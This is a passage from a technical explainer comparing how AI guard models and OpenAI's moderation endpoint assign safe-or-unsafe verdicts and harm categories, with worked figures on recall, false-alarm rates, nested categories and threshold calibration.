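| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 0.692 | 0.787 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 0.798 | 0.716 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 0.842 | 0.943 |
| Overall verdict | 6,769 | 0.945 | 0.953 |

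Only the bottom row measures the shared verdict. The category scores come from the one-category mode, with items from the other five categories counted as negatives. They show how well the model recognises a harm when the prompt asks only about that harm, not how accurately it lists categories after "unsafe" in normal use. The drop from 0.945 overall to 0.692 for sexual content therefore does not measure the loss caused by the gate.

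The two figures also have different baselines, since random scores would give about 0.48 for the overall verdict and 0.02 for sexual content. The rare categories also have few examples. Only about 22 of the 89 self-harm prompts would have been in the test set, so each accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of recall. Chance alone might explain why self-harm scored 0.842 for prompts and 0.943 for responses.

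For the mode with the full list, the table doesn't show the gate's recall for each category or how often Llama Guard gives the right category after "unsafe".

The scores also depend on whose taxonomy the test follows. On Meta's prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored 0.764. On OpenAI's own test data, with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and the endpoint 0.856. Adding a few examples of each category to the prompt raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872. Its scores for individual OpenAI categories were lower than for the safe-or-unsafe verdict, because it also had to identify the correct category. Llama Guard's own taxonomy does not separate hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence.

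### Llama Guard 3 and 4

Later versions kept the gate and changed the categories. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model with 13 harm categories and a fourteenth for abuse of code interpreters, which let a chatbot run programs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines them. Meta gives the same 14 categories and two-line format for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that also accepts images. The output is still either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by codes such as "S1,S2", and developers can still rewrite the list of categories.

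The new taxonomy splits Violence & Hate and drops Criminal Planning and its residual rule. The Ardan message now fits Hate and also Violent Crimes, whose examples include hate crimes. It might even fit Non-Violent Crimes, whose examples include arson. The definitions don't require the model to choose only one category. More messages should therefore have several correct categories, so incomplete lists and errors that spread along a list matter more than they did in 2023.

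In Meta's tests on chatbot responses, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 93.1% in English and 80.5% in a multilingual test, with false-alarm rates of 4.0% and 3.3%. For responses that involved tools, recall was 88.4% and the false-alarm rate was 17.6%. A response judged safe gets no category, so nearly a fifth of the harmful responses in the multilingual test could not be categorized, however good the model was at naming harms. These figures are averages, and the maximum recall for a particular category could be higher or lower.

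In another experiment, Meta used Llama Guard 3 to filter the prompts to the largest Llama 3 model, the model's responses, or both, and measured how much harmful responses decreased in each category. The results give a rough idea of how the categories differ.

| Category | Prompts filtered | Responses filtered | Both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% |
| Violent Crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% |
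| Suicide & Self-Harm | −62% | −31% | −62% |
| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% |
| Sexual Content | −100% | −100% | −100% |

A filter of this kind blocks an item whichever category the model names, so the figures measure the safe-or-unsafe verdict, not the choice of category. If the model ran with its full list of categories, they approximate the gate's recall for each type of harm. They vary far more than a single average could show, but they seem to rest on very few cases. The three figures for hate match 4/11, 9/11 and 10/11, and those for self-harm match 8/13, 4/13 and 8/13.

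Either filter can block an exchange, so the system has an extra chance to catch a harm, unlike with gates in series. The benefit disappears when both filters catch the same cases. For self-harm, filtering responses added nothing to filtering prompts. In English, using both filters also roughly doubled the refusal rate for harmless requests.

Llama Guard looks weaker in an independent test of the named categories. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) merged 12 hazards into seven categories and tested several guard models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had the highest macro-F1 of the candidates, at 0.517.

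This score combines harmful prompts that got a "safe" verdict with harmful prompts that got the wrong category, so it can't show how much the gate contributed to the errors. Merging categories also hides some mistakes, such as confusing hate with defamation, which doesn't lower the score because they form one category.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports false-alarm rates by risk category for Llama Guard 1 to 4. Its tables also include guard models with other taxonomies, so these rates, like CHILLGuard's category scores, must measure only the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

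Newer versions of Llama Guard have not clearly improved the verdict on text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 79.4 out of 100 on seven sets of English prompts, and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. On English responses, Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.7 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 67.5.

### Does a middle verdict soften the gate?

A safe-or-unsafe verdict discards information about severity. When Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built *SalamahBench*, a safety test for Arabic language models, they dropped the severity levels in one source dataset because a two-way scheme could not use them.

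Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, classifies content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Content is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or on the service's policy. Developers treat controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Human annotators had supplied few controversial examples, so the Qwen team derived the label from disagreements between models. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one was stricter. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item as controversial if the pair disagreed. The label therefore marks items close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

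The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the label to test the label's effect. The table shows F1 scores for three of the seven prompt sets and unweighted averages over all seven.

| | Two verdicts | Three, strict mode | Three, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all seven | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

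The middle label brought no average gain on prompts when either mode was fixed in advance. Choosing the better mode for each dataset raised the average to 89.4, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses this method for the averages in its main comparisons. On responses, strict mode averaged 83.1, about one point more than the two-verdict model.

A developer with labelled messages from their own service could get some of the gain on prompts by choosing a mode that suits the service's policy. But the test doesn't include a two-verdict model with an adjusted threshold, so it can't show that the middle label does more than offer a choice of two thresholds.

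The middle verdict, "controversial", preserves more information about borderline messages. According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, a controversial prompt can receive a harm category, just as an unsafe one can. If the Ardan message were labeled controversial, a system in loose mode would let it through, but the log could still show the suspected kind of harm. The verdict still acts as a gate, now between "safe" and "controversial", because a harmful message judged "safe" gets no category. The controversial label is also little help with a harmful message that both the strict and the lenient model would call safe.

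The Qwen team tested category naming separately, using only unsafe prompts and responses. The 4-billion-parameter model named most categories well but had trouble with copyright violations, which were rare. These results are evidence about P(category | unsafe), the second factor in the Llama Guard formula, not about the gate.

A streaming version checks a chatbot's response while the chatbot is still writing it. For every token, it computes severity and category in parallel from the same internal representation, so it can score categories without first reaching an "unsafe" verdict.

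The system reintroduces a gate when it uses these outputs. It flags a response only when two consecutive tokens are classified as unsafe or controversial, and it takes the category from the second token. The Qwen team added this rule to prevent spurious flags, but it also means a single correct detection isn't enough to flag a response.

The streaming model computes category scores even when its verdict is "safe", so a developer could log them. They would be most useful for harmful messages that the verdict missed, because training applied the category loss only to unsafe and controversial examples. But the scores always add up to 100%, so even a harmless recipe gets a most likely harm category, and that category alone does not distinguish the recipe from a missed threat.

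## What does ShieldGemma gain and lose by asking about each harm separately?

ShieldGemma, a family of open guard models from Google, answers a separate yes-or-no question about each harm instead of giving one shared safe-or-unsafe verdict. A "no" for hate speech therefore can't prevent a "yes" for harassment. Llama Guard offers this as an optional mode, but ShieldGemma always works this way. But each extra question is another chance to flag a harmless message.

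*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three text models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2 language models. The taxonomy has six harm types, none nested inside another: sexually explicit information, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity and profanity. The Ardan message belongs under hate speech, whose definition includes calls to violence against protected groups. There is no child category for threatening hate, so no gate can block that label, but the system also can't distinguish the threat from a slur.

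### From two tokens to a score

Each prompt contains the message, a single policy and the question of whether the message violates that policy. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No", and the software reads the probabilities of those two tokens. The prompt also includes an instruction to reason step by step, but the reasoning would come after the answer and can't affect the score.

With LL for the log-likelihood of a token (the natural logarithm of its probability), the score is

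score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α).

T is a temperature and α is a smoothing constant. Zeng and colleagues set T = 1 and α = 0 in their main tests, which reduces the formula to P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.30, the score is 0.67. Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.59, while keeping T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 lowers it to 0.64. Both changes move scores closer to 0.5 but never across it. When α is 0, changing T doesn't change how messages rank, so AUPRC stays the same. But a developer who flags everything above 0.6 would catch this message at T = 1 and miss it at T = 2.

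The overall score is the highest of the category scores. With one threshold for all categories, the system flags a message whenever at least one detector does. Suppose the Ardan message scores 0.4 for hate speech and 0.7 for harassment. Its overall score is 0.7, so at a threshold of 0.5 the system flags it despite missing the hate speech. That miss does not affect the other categories, since recall for each category depends only on its own detector.

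Using the highest score as the overall score can understate the probability that a message violates at least one policy. A message that scores 0.45 on three policies gets the same overall score as one that scores 0.45 on a single policy and zero on the rest, although the first may be much more likely to violate at least one.

### False alarms add up

Consider only messages that violate no policy, and suppose that each of six detectors wrongly flags 1% of them. If all six flag the same messages, the combined false-alarm rate is 1%. If they never flag the same message, it is 6%. In general, with f₁ to f₆ for the separate rates and F for the combined one,

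the largest fᵢ ≤ F ≤ f₁ + … + f₆,

and if the errors are independent,

F = 1 − (1 − f₁) × … × (1 − f₆).

If six independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, their combined rate is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.85%. With 14 categories, as in Llama Guard 3, it would be 13.1%. The combined rate can't be lower than the highest individual rate, so a single oversensitive detector with a rate of 3% keeps it at 3% or more.

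A developer who can tolerate a total false-alarm rate of only 1% must raise the thresholds, which lowers recall. How much recall falls depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless messages. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, and each detector has a recall of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| False alarms of the six detectors | Combined rate at 1% each | Rate allowed per detector for a 1% total | Recall at that rate |
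|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Independent | 5.85% | 0.167% | 75% |
| Never coincide | 6% | 0.167% | 75% |

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful and each violates one policy. With a 1% false positive rate per detector and independent errors, the detectors for the violated policies catch 900 of the harmful messages, but the system also flags about 5,790 harmless ones, so precision is about 13%. At the stricter setting, those detectors catch 750 harmful messages and the system flags 990 harmless ones, so precision is 43%.

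A shared verdict with the same 90% recall at a 1% false alarm rate, followed by a naming step that is right nine times out of ten, would catch and correctly name 81% of harmful messages. On these assumptions, removing the gate lowers recall. Removing it would instead raise recall if a detector for one harm were sufficiently more accurate than a verdict covering all six, or if the detectors' false alarms overlapped heavily. Overlap is plausible because the same model reads the same message each time. Overlapping false alarms help here, unlike in a gated system, because they reduce the number of harmless messages flagged.

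Unlike Llama Guard's single verdict score, separate scores also let a developer divide the false-positive allowance unequally. For example, the detector for dangerous content could have a rate of 0.5% and the other five 0.1% each, which keeps the total at or below 1% however much their false positives overlap. Under the same normal curves, recall would be about 85% for the first detector and 70% for the others.

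### Could one prompt hold every policy?

Checking a message against six policies takes six model calls. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed several guard models on the same graphics processor. The largest ShieldGemma took 85 milliseconds on a short input of 64 tokens and 314 on one of 1,024. Because it generates only one token, it was faster than a much smaller Qwen3Guard model, which took over 420 milliseconds even on short inputs. But if each timed call covered one policy, as the single token suggests, six calls in a row would take between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds. Running the calls in batches helps only a little. At the 18 calls a second measured for batches of eight, the model could check about three messages a second against all six policies.

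Caching can avoid some of the repeated work by reusing the model's computations for any opening text that two prompts share. When ShieldGemma checks a user's message, the message comes before the policy, so all six calls can reuse the computations for it. When it checks a chatbot's response, the response comes after the policy, so the model must process it again for each call.

A developer might prefer to put all the policies in one prompt. The user gaussfer reported trying this without success in *Check for all the policies at once*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A Google representative replied that the longer input could significantly degrade performance and recommended checking one policy at a time. ShieldGemma's training prompts also contained one policy each, so a prompt listing several would differ from them.

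Other models don't always benefit from separate questions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 synthetic chatbot conversations, each with its own safety rules. The models either read all the rules together and listed every violated one, or judged one rule at a time. The scores below are the percentage of conversations in which the predicted set of violated rules matched the true set. They are averaged over four levels of tolerance, the strictest of which required an exact match.

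| | Independent rules, whole policy | Independent rules, one at a time | Rules with exceptions and conditions, whole policy | Rules with exceptions and conditions, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 56.8 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 64.5 | 56.8 | 69.9 |

The gains on rules with exceptions and conditions were large partly because the one-rule prompts already picked out the relevant context. On the independent rules, which are closer to ShieldGemma's six policies, the guard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard gained 8.5 points from separate questions, while the general-purpose GPT-5.5 lost 6.2. GPT-5.5 may use neighbouring rules to work out what each one doesn't cover. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.5 refused more cases when it read whole policies, and the scores exclude refusals.

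### What the 2024 test measured

Zeng and colleagues generated most of their data with Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. They selected 15,000 of about 134,000 items, half prompts and half responses, and used 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing. They favoured items that were hard for an earlier Gemma model to classify. The test set contains far more borderline material than ordinary traffic, so false-alarm rates measured on it would not apply to a live service.

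Three people rated each item, and the majority decided its labels.

| Label | Test examples |
|---|---|
| No harm | 2,671 |
| Hate speech | 895 |
| Dangerous content | 383 |
| Sexually explicit | 360 |
| Harassment | 239 |
| Violence | 70 |
| Obscenity and profanity | 40 |

The counts add up to more than 4,500 because 141 examples have several harm labels. These are about 8% of the harmful examples, so the test provides limited evidence on whether ShieldGemma finds every harm in a message. The team trained the models on all six harm types but gives separate results only for the four most common. The detectors for the other two harm types, violence and obscenity, still count towards the overall score on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts, so they can cause false alarms there.

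In judging whether prompts were harmful overall, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 0.894, compared with 0.847 for GPT-4. On responses, the scores were 0.817 and 0.749. The team reports that all three ShieldGemma models beat GPT-4 by a much wider margin on individual harms. GPT-4 marked 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment.

Some hate speech is also harassment, so not all of these answers were wrong. But at most 141 of the 895 hate examples, or 16%, had a second label of any kind. If the 76% refers to all 895, GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators on at least 60% of them. Its precision for harassment would then be at most about 31%, even if it found every real case.

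Asking about one policy at a time may contribute to this confusion. GPT-4 received the same kind of prompt as ShieldGemma, and a prompt about harassment doesn't mention that hate speech has its own policy. A model that hasn't learned the annotators' boundary between the two may therefore answer "Yes" to abuse aimed at an ethnic group. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours ShieldGemma because, unlike GPT-4, it was trained on data similar to the test set.

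These results are for the 2024 models. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page still lists these three text models, but newer guards now outperform them. In a comparison that Zaratiana and colleagues published in May 2026, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averaged an F1 of 69.6 out of 100 on five sets of prompts, against 82.5 for Llama Guard 4 and 88.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma scored 80.5 on OpenAI's moderation data but only 57.3 on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts.

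### Caught under the wrong name

The overall scores don't reflect GPT-4's confusion because the highest-score rule counts a hate message as a success even if only the harassment detector flags it. The confusion matters if different teams review different harms, or if someone uses the labels to measure how common each harm is, but not if the system only has to block harmful messages.

It can also make supposedly separate categories depend on one another. Suppose the hate detector catches 70 of 100 hateful messages and the harassment detector catches 20 of the other 30, so overall recall is 90%. If the developer of a debating forum then switches off the harassment policy because it keeps flagging forceful arguments, recall for hateful messages falls to 70%, even though the hate detector hasn't changed.

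A harm without a policy of its own may still trigger another detector. *LPG* (2026) tested this in models that read a whole list of policies at once, by deleting only the policies that each unsafe item violated so that the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its answer to "safe" for 64% of the items, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so for only 36%. The models therefore still labelled many items "unsafe" under policies that didn't cover them. This can protect users from harms that the developer forgot to list, but it also means that removing a policy doesn't reliably permit what the policy banned.

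Other harms without a policy may go undetected. *Poly-Guard* reports that the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma found 1.0% of violations in finance and 1.5% in law. These areas include insider trading and forged evidence, which none of ShieldGemma's six policies mentions. The missing policies probably explain part of the result. A high threshold could also contribute, since the model found only 29% to 35% of violations on social media, where several of its policies apply.

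Cybersecurity has no policy of its own either, yet the same model flagged 52% of violations there. The dataset has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and the model's F1 score implies a precision of about 51%, so it must have flagged safe examples almost as often. This suggests it was reacting to the topic.

### ShieldGemma 2 and images

The image version also asks about each harm separately. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a 4-billion-parameter model with three policies, on sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. The model uses the same score formula, and the team recommends caching because most of the input stays the same from one policy to the next. According to Hugging Face's *ShieldGemma 2* documentation, the software builds one prompt for every pair of image and policy, so ten images and five policies produce 50 prompts. Developers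 can write their own policies, but the team fine-tuned the model only for the original three.

The team tested each policy on a separate set of about 500 synthetic images. The published precision and recall, together with the share of violating images in each set, are enough to calculate the false-alarm rates.

| Policy | Precision | Recall | Violating share of test images | Implied false-alarm rate |
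|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% | 89.7% | 39% | 8% |
| Dangerous | 95.6% | 91.9% | 67% | 9% |
| Violent | 80.3% | 90.4% | 32% | 10% |

If these rates applied to the same harmless images, a system that used all three policies would wrongly flag between 10% and 27% of them, or about 25% if the errors were independent. The per-policy scores don't measure this combined effect. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary images, because the team chose the thresholds for these test sets, which contain many violations. On 603 images from an outside benchmark, the false-alarm rate was 11.3% for dangerous content and 4.1% for violence.

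That outside benchmark originally covered 11 kinds of unsafe image, including hate and deception. The ShieldGemma team kept only the examples closest to its three policies and relabelled them, so the results can't show how the model handles the other harms.

### GLiGuard scores every category in one pass

GLiGuard, a small model (0.3 billion parameters) that Zaratiana and colleagues built at Fastino Labs, avoids repeated calls by scoring every label in one pass. It reads the message together with a list of tasks and their possible labels. The tasks include judging the message safe or unsafe and checking it for 14 categories of harm and 11 strategies for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. In the timing test, a pass took 26 to 73 milliseconds.

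The model computes the safety verdict and the category scores from the same encoding of the input, but even a "safe" verdict does not stop or change the scores. Unlike ShieldGemma's separate prompts, this encoding includes all the labels on the list, so adding or removing one category can affect the scores of the others.

Here the final decision depends on the categories, rather than the reverse. If the model predicts any harm category, the decision becomes "unsafe" even if the safety verdict was "safe". This is another version of the rule that one positive detector is enough. It catches some harmful prompts that the safety verdict missed, but also causes more false alarms. Zaratiana and colleagues measured F1 on five sets of prompts with and without the category rule.

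| | OpenAI moderation data | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdict alone | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Verdict or any harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

The gains came mainly on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which have few harmless prompts to flag by mistake. Adding the 11 strategies as triggers lowered the score on OpenAI's data to 66.9 and the average to 87.3. On responses, the category rule left the average unchanged at 82.7. The team chose the rule by its average on these same benchmarks, so the 0.7-point gain on prompts is probably slightly overstated.

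A category normally needs a score of 0.5, but if no label reaches that level, the model returns the highest-scoring one. This makes the rule more sensitive than the 0.5 threshold suggests. A prompt that scores 0.35 for "hate", 0.30 for "benign" and less for everything else would get the label "hate" and a final decision of "unsafe".

The benchmarks score only the final decision, so they don't show how often GLiGuard names the right harm. In one published example, it labelled a prompt admiring mass murderers as hate and discrimination. The benchmark counted this as a false alarm. Zaratiana and colleagues consider the flag justified, but even if they are right, hate is not the obvious category.

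GLiGuard does have a gate in its training data. GPT-4.1 assigned a harm category only to examples that people had already labelled unsafe, and all the others were automatically labelled "benign". As in OLID, a threat that an annotator wrongly marked as safe therefore lost its finer label, which in GLiGuard's data was replaced with "benign". GPT-4.1 chose only one category per example, so GLiGuard learned from single-category examples, as the first Llama Guard probably did, even though GLiGuard can return several categories.

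## What happens when OpenAI's subcategories are scored independently of their parents?

OpenAI's moderation endpoint has nested categories but scores each one separately. Hate and threatening hate each have a score and a yes-or-no flag, so the endpoint can flag a message as threatening hate even if it fails to flag it as hate. What happens to the message then depends on which results the developer's software reads. ShieldGemma also scores its categories separately, but they aren't nested, so a parent and child can't contradict each other.

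### The 2022 taxonomy and its eight scores

Markov and colleagues' taxonomy has five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have subcategories that reflect severity. The mildest hate subcategories cover neutral mentions of a group and quotations of hate speech for commentary, which don't count as undesired. More severe ones cover derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements, followed by threats and calls for violence, such as the Ardan message. The team wanted these distinctions because a call to kill a group can have different repercussions from a claim that its members are dishonest.

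The 2022 model scored only the most severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. It had eight outputs, one for each of these subcategories and one for each top-level category.

A small GPT model converted the text into a list of numbers. Eight separate networks, called heads, each turned those numbers into one score, using a hidden layer of 256 units. The team also tried a single deeper network with eight outputs, but separate heads reduced interference between categories better and needed fewer parameters. In a shared network, a change that improves the self-harm score can also shift the hate score.

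The separate heads' errors aren't statistically independent, because all eight heads use the same encoding of the text. If that encoding fails to represent the Ardans as an ethnic group, both hate heads become less accurate. Even so, nothing in this design keeps a child's score below its parent's. The heads can learn this relation from training examples that carry both labels, but a child can still score higher than its parent on a new message.

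### How rare were the severe subcategories?

Markov and colleagues found hate in 0.17% of random samples of OpenAI's production traffic and threatening hate in 0.03%, which matches the earlier example of 170 hateful and 30 threatening messages per 100,000. These rates are historical, and the lower one is very uncertain. The experiment drew about 6,000 random samples for labelling, so if the percentages come from those, 0.03% is about two messages. The team also reported a rate of 0.017% for user prompts, which would be one message in 6,000 on average.

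The team classed 96.57% of the random samples as safe, which leaves 3.43%. The rates for the five top-level categories add up to only 2.78%, so some of the remaining samples had no top-level label. Adding the three severe subcategories brings the total to 3.30%, which is still too low. Annotators may sometimes have recorded a severe subcategory without its parent, and a model trained on such labels would learn to do the same.

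### What has OpenAI published about the current model?

OpenAI replaced the older model in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new model builds on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text and adds categories for illicit activity. It has six parent categories and seven children. Its internal design may differ from the 2022 model's. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) refers readers to the 2022 paper for data collection and labelling, but doesn't specify whether the current model has separate heads or a rule that links parents to children.

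The same document gives an AUPRC for each category on text. The table compares these scores with the 2022 results on public data.

| Parent / child | Parent, 2022 | Child, 2022 | Parent, current | Child, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate / threatening | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.790 | 0.711 |
| Sexual / minors | 0.970 | 0.764 | 0.950 | 0.872 |
| Violence / graphic | 0.737 | 0.606 | 0.875 | 0.822 |
| Harassment / threatening | 0.619 | – | 0.832 | 0.637 |
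| Self-harm / intent | 0.807 | – | 0.841 | 0.826 |
| Self-harm / instructions | 0.807 | – | 0.841 | 0.673 |
| Illicit / violent | – | – | 0.747 | 0.725 |

Every child scores below its parent, but this doesn't prove that the children are harder to recognise, because a rarer category has a lower baseline. The order can also reverse, as it did when one version of the 2022 model scored 0.851 for threatening hate and 0.843 for hate on a validation set from production traffic. On the same set, that version scored 0.443 for graphic violence and 0.640 for violence.

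The small drop for hate between 2022 and the current model is weak evidence of a decline. OpenAI links to the same public dataset for both, but the newer results include categories that the 2022 taxonomy lacked, so the labels must differ somewhat. The tests also date from the model's release in 2024. Separate AUPRC figures can't show how often a child's score exceeds its parent's.

### Four combinations of flags

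OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the endpoint, defines the overall flag as true if any category is flagged. A parent and its child can produce four combinations of flags, and the table shows how three kinds of software would respond to each combination for hate.

| Endpoint's flags | Reads only "hate" | Reads only the overall flag | Reads "hate/threatening" only after a yes for "hate" |
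|---|---|---|---|
| Hate yes, threatening yes | Acts on hate | Acts on an unnamed harm | Acts on threatening hate |
| Hate yes, threatening no | Acts on hate | Acts on an unnamed harm | Acts on hate |
| Hate no, threatening yes | Does nothing | Acts on an unnamed harm | Does nothing |
| Hate no, threatening no | Does nothing | Acts only if another category is flagged | Does nothing |

If the endpoint flags the Ardan message for threatening hate but not for hate, software that reads only the parent category lets it through. So does software that checks the subcategory only when the parent is flagged, because the developer has added a dependency that the endpoint's output doesn't have.

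Suppose the endpoint receives 100 messages that contain threatening hate. It flags both hate and threatening hate for 75 of them, only hate for 5, only threatening hate for 10, and neither for 10. Software that reads the child category directly identifies 85 threats, but only 75 if it also requires the hate flag. Software that reads only the parent catches 80 messages but can't distinguish them from hate without threats. The overall flag catches at least 90, and more if the violence category flags some of the others. But it also combines the false alarms of all 13 categories, as ShieldGemma's highest-score rule does with its six.

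OpenAI's *Moderation* guide recommends starting with the overall flag and then using the categories and scores for tasks such as logging and routing. A flag on any subcategory also sets the overall flag, so this order misses nothing at OpenAI's own thresholds, but it can miss messages if a developer chooses a lower one. Suppose OpenAI flags threatening hate at 0.5 and a developer wants to review everything above 0.2. If a message scores 0.3 and triggers no other category, its overall flag is false, and software that checks scores only on flagged messages will miss it.

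Some software combines the categories differently. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the endpoint returns the highest category score as the main score, as ShieldGemma does, along with the full breakdown, according to its documentation page *openai moderation*. This keeps a high child score even if the parent's score is low.

### When is a contradiction an error?

Under hierarchical consistency, a message can't be more likely to be threatening hate than to be hate. If the endpoint scores the subcategory higher than its parent, at least one of the scores is wrong as a probability.

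A child category can score higher than its parent without producing contradictory flags. If both thresholds are 0.5, scores of 0.90 for hate and 0.95 for threatening hate mean that both categories are flagged. A contradiction can also occur when the parent scores higher, if the thresholds differ. If hate scores 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5, and threatening hate scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.3, only the child is flagged. A developer might choose those thresholds because a missed threat is more serious than a missed insult.

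In the sample output in OpenAI's guide, one subcategory scores higher than its parent. For a frame from a war film, harassment scores 0.0012 and threatening harassment scores 0.0022. The other six parent-child pairs are in the expected order. This example shows only that the output format allows a subcategory to score higher than its parent, since both scores are tiny, neither category is flagged, and neither supports image input.

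Apidog's *Open AI (ChatGPT)*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's early documentation, includes a response in which the model text-moderation-001 flags the sentence "I want to kill them" as threatening hate but not as hate. The sentence doesn't identify a protected group, so the parent may well be right and the child wrong. Forcing the parent to agree with the child would then have added a second false alarm. The example response in OpenAI's current reference has consistent flags, with harassment and threatening harassment both positive, as are violence and graphic violence.

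A yes for a subcategory and a no for its parent can both be correct, because not all of the current definitions are strictly nested. The parent category "self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A person who writes that they intend to hurt themselves fits "self-harm/intent" but might not be doing any of those three things. Software that reads only "self-harm" could then overlook someone who needs help.

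OpenAI defines "illicit/violent" differently in its guide and its technical reference. In the guide, the subcategory covers illicit content that also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. In the technical reference, it also covers advice on procuring any weapon, so advice on buying a hunting rifle legally could belong to the child but not to the parent.

### "Sexual" covers images, but "sexual/minors" doesn't

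Six of the 13 categories accept images: the two for violence, the three for self-harm, and "sexual". The subcategory "sexual/minors" accepts only text. If a developer submits an image alone, the endpoint can flag it as sexual but can't assess whether it shows a minor.

According to OpenAI's guide, unsupported categories get a score of 0. That zero means the category was not assessed, but software can easily treat it as a finding that no minor is present. If the parent category is flagged, the output also looks the same as a result in which the model checked both categories and rejected the subcategory.

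Checking for a score of exactly zero isn't a reliable way to detect a missing assessment. In the guide's sample, the score for "sexual/minors" is about 0.00000016, even though the input is an image. The response also lists the input types each score applies to, and the list for "sexual/minors" is empty. This list lets a developer tell a low score from a missing assessment. If a user posts an image with a caption, the list for "sexual/minors" can contain only "text", so a low score describes only the caption.

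For hate, harassment and illicit activity, neither the parent category nor its subcategory supports images. If someone photographs a placard with the Ardan message and posts only the photo, the endpoint can't assess it for hate or threatening hate. The violence category might still flag the photo, which would set the overall flag without indicating hate.

OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* states that the endpoint can't replace dedicated tools for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In a newer version of the endpoint's guide, OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to the general moderation model. Approved organisations can use a separate image classifier, for which OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November. The classifier needs its own request, so a developer who only asks for moderation scores alongside a chatbot's response doesn't get this check.

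The separate classifier fills the gap in coverage, but it misses abuse images of Black children more often than those of other groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the model card. Average recall for the category would hide this difference.

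### Why do fixed thresholds need recalibration?

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm. For example, about 40% of the messages that score 0.4 for threatening hate should be threatening hate. OpenAI introduced calibrated scores in 2024 and expected them to be much more consistent across future models. A post on its developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, says that thresholds chosen for one model should work very similarly with the next. In its current guide, however, OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on category scores may need recalibration.

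Calibration alone doesn't preserve recall at a fixed threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are threats, and a more accurate model replaces an old one. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

| Model | Score | Messages with this score | Threats among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.4 | 200 | 80 |
| Old | 0.025 | 800 | 20 |
| New | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| New | 0.25 | 200 | 50 |
| New | 0.007 | 750 | 5 |

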